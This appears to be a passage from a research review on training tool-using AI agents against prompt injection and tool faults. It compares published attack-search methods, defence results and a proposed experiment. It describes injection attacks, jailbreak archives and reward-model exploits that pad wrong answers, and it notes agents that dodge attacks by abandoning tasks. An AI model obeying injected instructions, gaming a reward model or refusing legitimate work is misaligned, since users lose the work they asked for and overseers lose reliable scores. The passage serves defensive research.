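The complete *PIPETTE* method adds two parts to the agent's ordinary reinforcement learning. One makes the agent check, before each action, whether the latest data contains instructions and whether its planned tool call serves the user's task. The other rewards individual words to which the model assigns a higher probability when told to ignore the injection than when told to obey it.

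The table shows results before and after training. The evolutionary search, which stores its candidates in a MAP-Elites grid, was the stronger of the two search-based attacks.

| Agent | Tree search succeeds | Evolutionary search succeeds | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 7.5% → 0% | 17.5% → 2.5% | 40.2% → 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.0% → 2.5% | 70.0% → 5.0% | 93.8% → 92.8% |
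| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.0% → 5.0% | 92.5% → 10.0% | 50.5% → 49.5% |

These improvements are large, and all the training used tasks from another benchmark. However, the attack budget was limited, and a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks.

An ablation on Qwen3-4B used the fixed attack on 420 task pairs and measured clean performance on 97 tasks.

| Defence training | Attack succeeds | User's task completed under attack | Clean tasks completed |
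|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the checks added | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the word-level reward added | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks accounts for most of the drop in attack success. The other two parts mainly help the agent finish its work.

Task completion should be measured separately from attack success because an agent can become harder to attack by doing less. For example, a refund agent that hands every customer to a human would never pay out a wrong total. After fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B completed 15.5% of clean tasks, down from 40.2%. An agent that abandons most tasks gives an attacker fewer chances, so some of the low attack success rates after fine-tuning may come from lost ability.

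### Other evidence for variety

In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues used Rainbow Teaming to build 15 archives of 100 prompts each against Llama 2-chat 7B. They fine-tuned the model on safe answers to the prompts in 12 archives and kept the other three for testing. On the 300 test prompts, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's general abilities barely changed, with its score on a school maths test going from 22.4% to 21.9%.

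A second run of Rainbow Teaming, this time against the fine-tuned model, had a success rate of 39%, so the 0.3% rate is little evidence of what a new search could find. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on a different kind of set, so it doesn't show that the archive's variety caused the improvement.

*CHASE* (2026) has a better comparison. Its defender normally trains on attacks written by a model trained with reinforcement learning. *CHASE* also trained a second defender on attacks from PAIR, the prompt-refining method, and kept everything else in the training the same. The second defender resisted PAIR well but did much worse on attacks that work differently. It reduced attack success by 28.6% on average, compared with 43.2% for the original. However, the two sets of attacks may have differed in strength as well as variety.

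For tool faults, the closest result comes from Zhou and colleagues' AgentRobustBench. They trained a small agent on 16 types of altered task, such as misspelled requests and tools with misleading descriptions, all drawn equally often. The training included no runtime faults, such as timeouts or server errors. Compared with an agent trained only on clean tasks, theirs closed about 27% of the performance gap caused by runtime faults.

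The agent closed about the same share of the gap for misleading descriptions, which it had trained on. So training carried over to a new family, but the improvement was modest even on a familiar one. The runtime faults all produced an error and cleared after one call, so the result doesn't cover silent faults. Zhou and colleagues also didn't train an agent on only one type of fault for comparison, so they didn't measure the value of having 16 types.

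The closest study to the missing experiment on tool faults is about robots. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for simulated scenes in which a robot-control model fails. Each scene is described by 25 numbers that set things such as the positions of objects, the camera and the light. The archive is a 100 × 100 grid based on the model's internal activity when it first processes the scene.

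During the search, the model attempted each scene four times. A scene's fitness was its failure rate, but a scene in which all four attempts failed scored zero, because it might have been impossible and left no successful run to learn from. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its shortest successful run in each difficult scene, along with 10% of its original training data to limit forgetting.

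Across three robot-control models, training on this archive gave more robustness to unfamiliar, difficult scenes than training on random scenes or on scenes from a search that only maximised the failure rate. This is the best evidence here for an archive, since all the methods used the same kind of scene and the same model.

The random scenes were a fairly weak baseline, however, because they came from a narrow distribution around the default scene. A stratified sample would have drawn equally from the whole grid. The rule for discarding impossible scenes also removes some solvable ones, since a robot that succeeds in a scene 20% of the time will still fail four times in a row 41% of the time.

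### The same repair without an archive

Shihab and Afrin compared their archive with simpler search methods, which most of these studies do not do, and found that it did no better. They gave four search methods 45 evaluations per problem to find exploits, which are wrong maths solutions that a reward model prefers to correct ones, and counted the cells in which each method succeeded.

| Search method | Cells with an exploit |
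|---|---|
| Random edits | 48% |
| Trying every cell | 48% |
| MAP-Elites | 40% |
| Search for the highest score increase only | 12% |

On the half of the problems reserved for evaluation, random edits also reached 40%, and the single-objective search reached 18%. Either way, searching only for the strongest exploit covered far fewer cells, but wide coverage didn't require an archive. The grid had only 25 cells, so 45 evaluations were enough to try every cell with 20 left over.

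They then trained the reward model to score the edited solutions lower and attacked it again on 54 new problems. The archive supplied 20 training examples, and each of the other adversarial sets supplied 13.

| Training set | Problems with an exploit afterwards, by run | Average score increase |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 8 | 0.021 |
| Clean solutions only | 8, 8 | 0.021 |
| MAP-Elites archive | 2, 3, 4 | 0.006–0.009 |
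| Random edits | 2, 2 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Every cell | 2, 2 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Strongest exploits only | 2, 2 | 0.005 |

Differences of one or two problems could easily be chance, so the archive wasn't clearly worse, but it showed no advantage despite having more examples. Shihab and Afrin attribute the repair to training on exploits, wherever they came from, and value their archive for organising an audit.

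This result counts against the archive as a source of training data, but it is little evidence about whether variety helps. All 20 of the archive's training examples came from one family, in which the edit adds plausible checking steps around a wrong answer. The researchers had planned to leave one family out of training and test on it, but every exploit in the training half belonged to that family, so there was nothing left to train on. The study also concerns a reward model that scores text, and an agent that chooses actions over many steps may learn differently.

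### Search costs and stratified samples

*PIPETTE* describes archive search as requiring too much computation to produce training data. Its evolutionary search can make 248 attempts on each task pair, so running it on all 560 training pairs could take 138,880 rollouts. The paper's adversary makes 72 attempts per step for 250 steps, or 18,000 rollouts in total. It needs fewer because what it learns on one task helps on the next.

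This argument applies to an archive that starts again for each task. The refund archive could use one grid for all requests, since "order total 5% too high on every call" works on any order. In the earlier estimate, filling 18 places in that archive took 7,200 rollouts. Each fault in a shared archive still needs a fairness check on each new request, and the strongest fault for one request may be harmless on another.

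An alternative that takes less compute is a stratified sample, which has the same number of random faults from every cell. When the cells depend only on fault settings, a program can draw the sample without running the agent. The training rollouts then show which faults are too easy or too hard.

Whether a search is worth the effort depends mainly on how rare useful faults are within a cell. If 30% of the possible faults in a cell are useful, eight random draws have a 94% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are useful, the chance is about 8%, and reaching 95% would take roughly 300 draws. A tester can estimate the share of useful faults by trying a few dozen random faults per cell before building anything more complicated.

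On that basis, a stratified sample should be enough for most of the refund agent's 12 cells. A timeout has few settings that matter, and almost any permanent permission error forces the agent to find another source. Search looks more useful for wrong data, where a convincing error may have to fit the item prices, the customer's message and earlier results. Search also helps once the agent has improved so much that random faults seldom defeat it. In Faro and colleagues' dice experiments, mutating the settings more than doubled the trained model's accuracy compared with using random settings alone.

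Search is also useful when an archive's cells are defined by the agent's response, because nobody can sample from such a cell directly. The robot archive had cells of this kind, which may partly explain why its results were better than those of Shihab and Afrin's archive.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether an archive helps a tool-using agent, researchers could train copies of the same agent on four sets of tasks:

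- faults from a MAP-Elites archive;
- a stratified random sample from the same grid;
- faults from an adversary that only maximises the failure rate;
- clean tasks only.

Each copy should get the same total number of rollouts, including any used for search. If that total is 20,000 and the archive's search uses 6,000, 14,000 are left for training, while the copy trained on the stratified sample can use nearly all 20,000. Training another copy on the stratified sample for only 14,000 rollouts would show whether the archive's faults improve robustness more per training rollout. All the copies that train on faults should use the same share of clean tasks.

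The main test should use whole fault families that were absent from training. For the refund agent, the families could be explicit errors, missing data, wrong data and misreported payments. In each of four rounds, the researchers would remove one family from the seeds, the grid and the mutation options, train the agent on the other three and test it on the one they removed. Holding out server errors while training on timeouts would make the test too easy, since both call for a retry.

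A short trial should come first, to confirm that each family defeats the untrained agent often enough for a gain from training to be measurable. Shihab and Afrin also tested their repaired model on reworded exploits, but these had worked on only 3.7% of problems before the repair, which left little room for improvement.

The test also needs more than 40 tasks, because with 40 it can reliably detect a difference between two agents only if the gap is about 30 percentage points or more. With 400 tasks per family, it can detect a gap of about ten points, although variation between training runs adds uncertainty. Three runs for each combination of fault set and held-out family, plus three on clean tasks, would take 39 training runs and 780,000 rollouts before any testing.

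The researchers should choose the main measure before they see any results, and check outcomes in the shop's database. They should then test each trained agent against a new adversary, because Rainbow Teaming's fine-tuned model looked almost perfect until a new search for attacks began. With every robustness figure, they should report results on clean tasks and the number of needless checks and handoffs to a human.

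The possible results on the held-out families would support different conclusions.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The archive beats the stratified sample | The search is worth its cost |
| The two are equal, and both beat the single-objective set | Variety helps, but a plain sample provides it |
| All three fault sets are equal and beat clean training | Practice with faults helps, whatever their variety |
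| No fault set beats clean training | The lessons don't carry over to new families |
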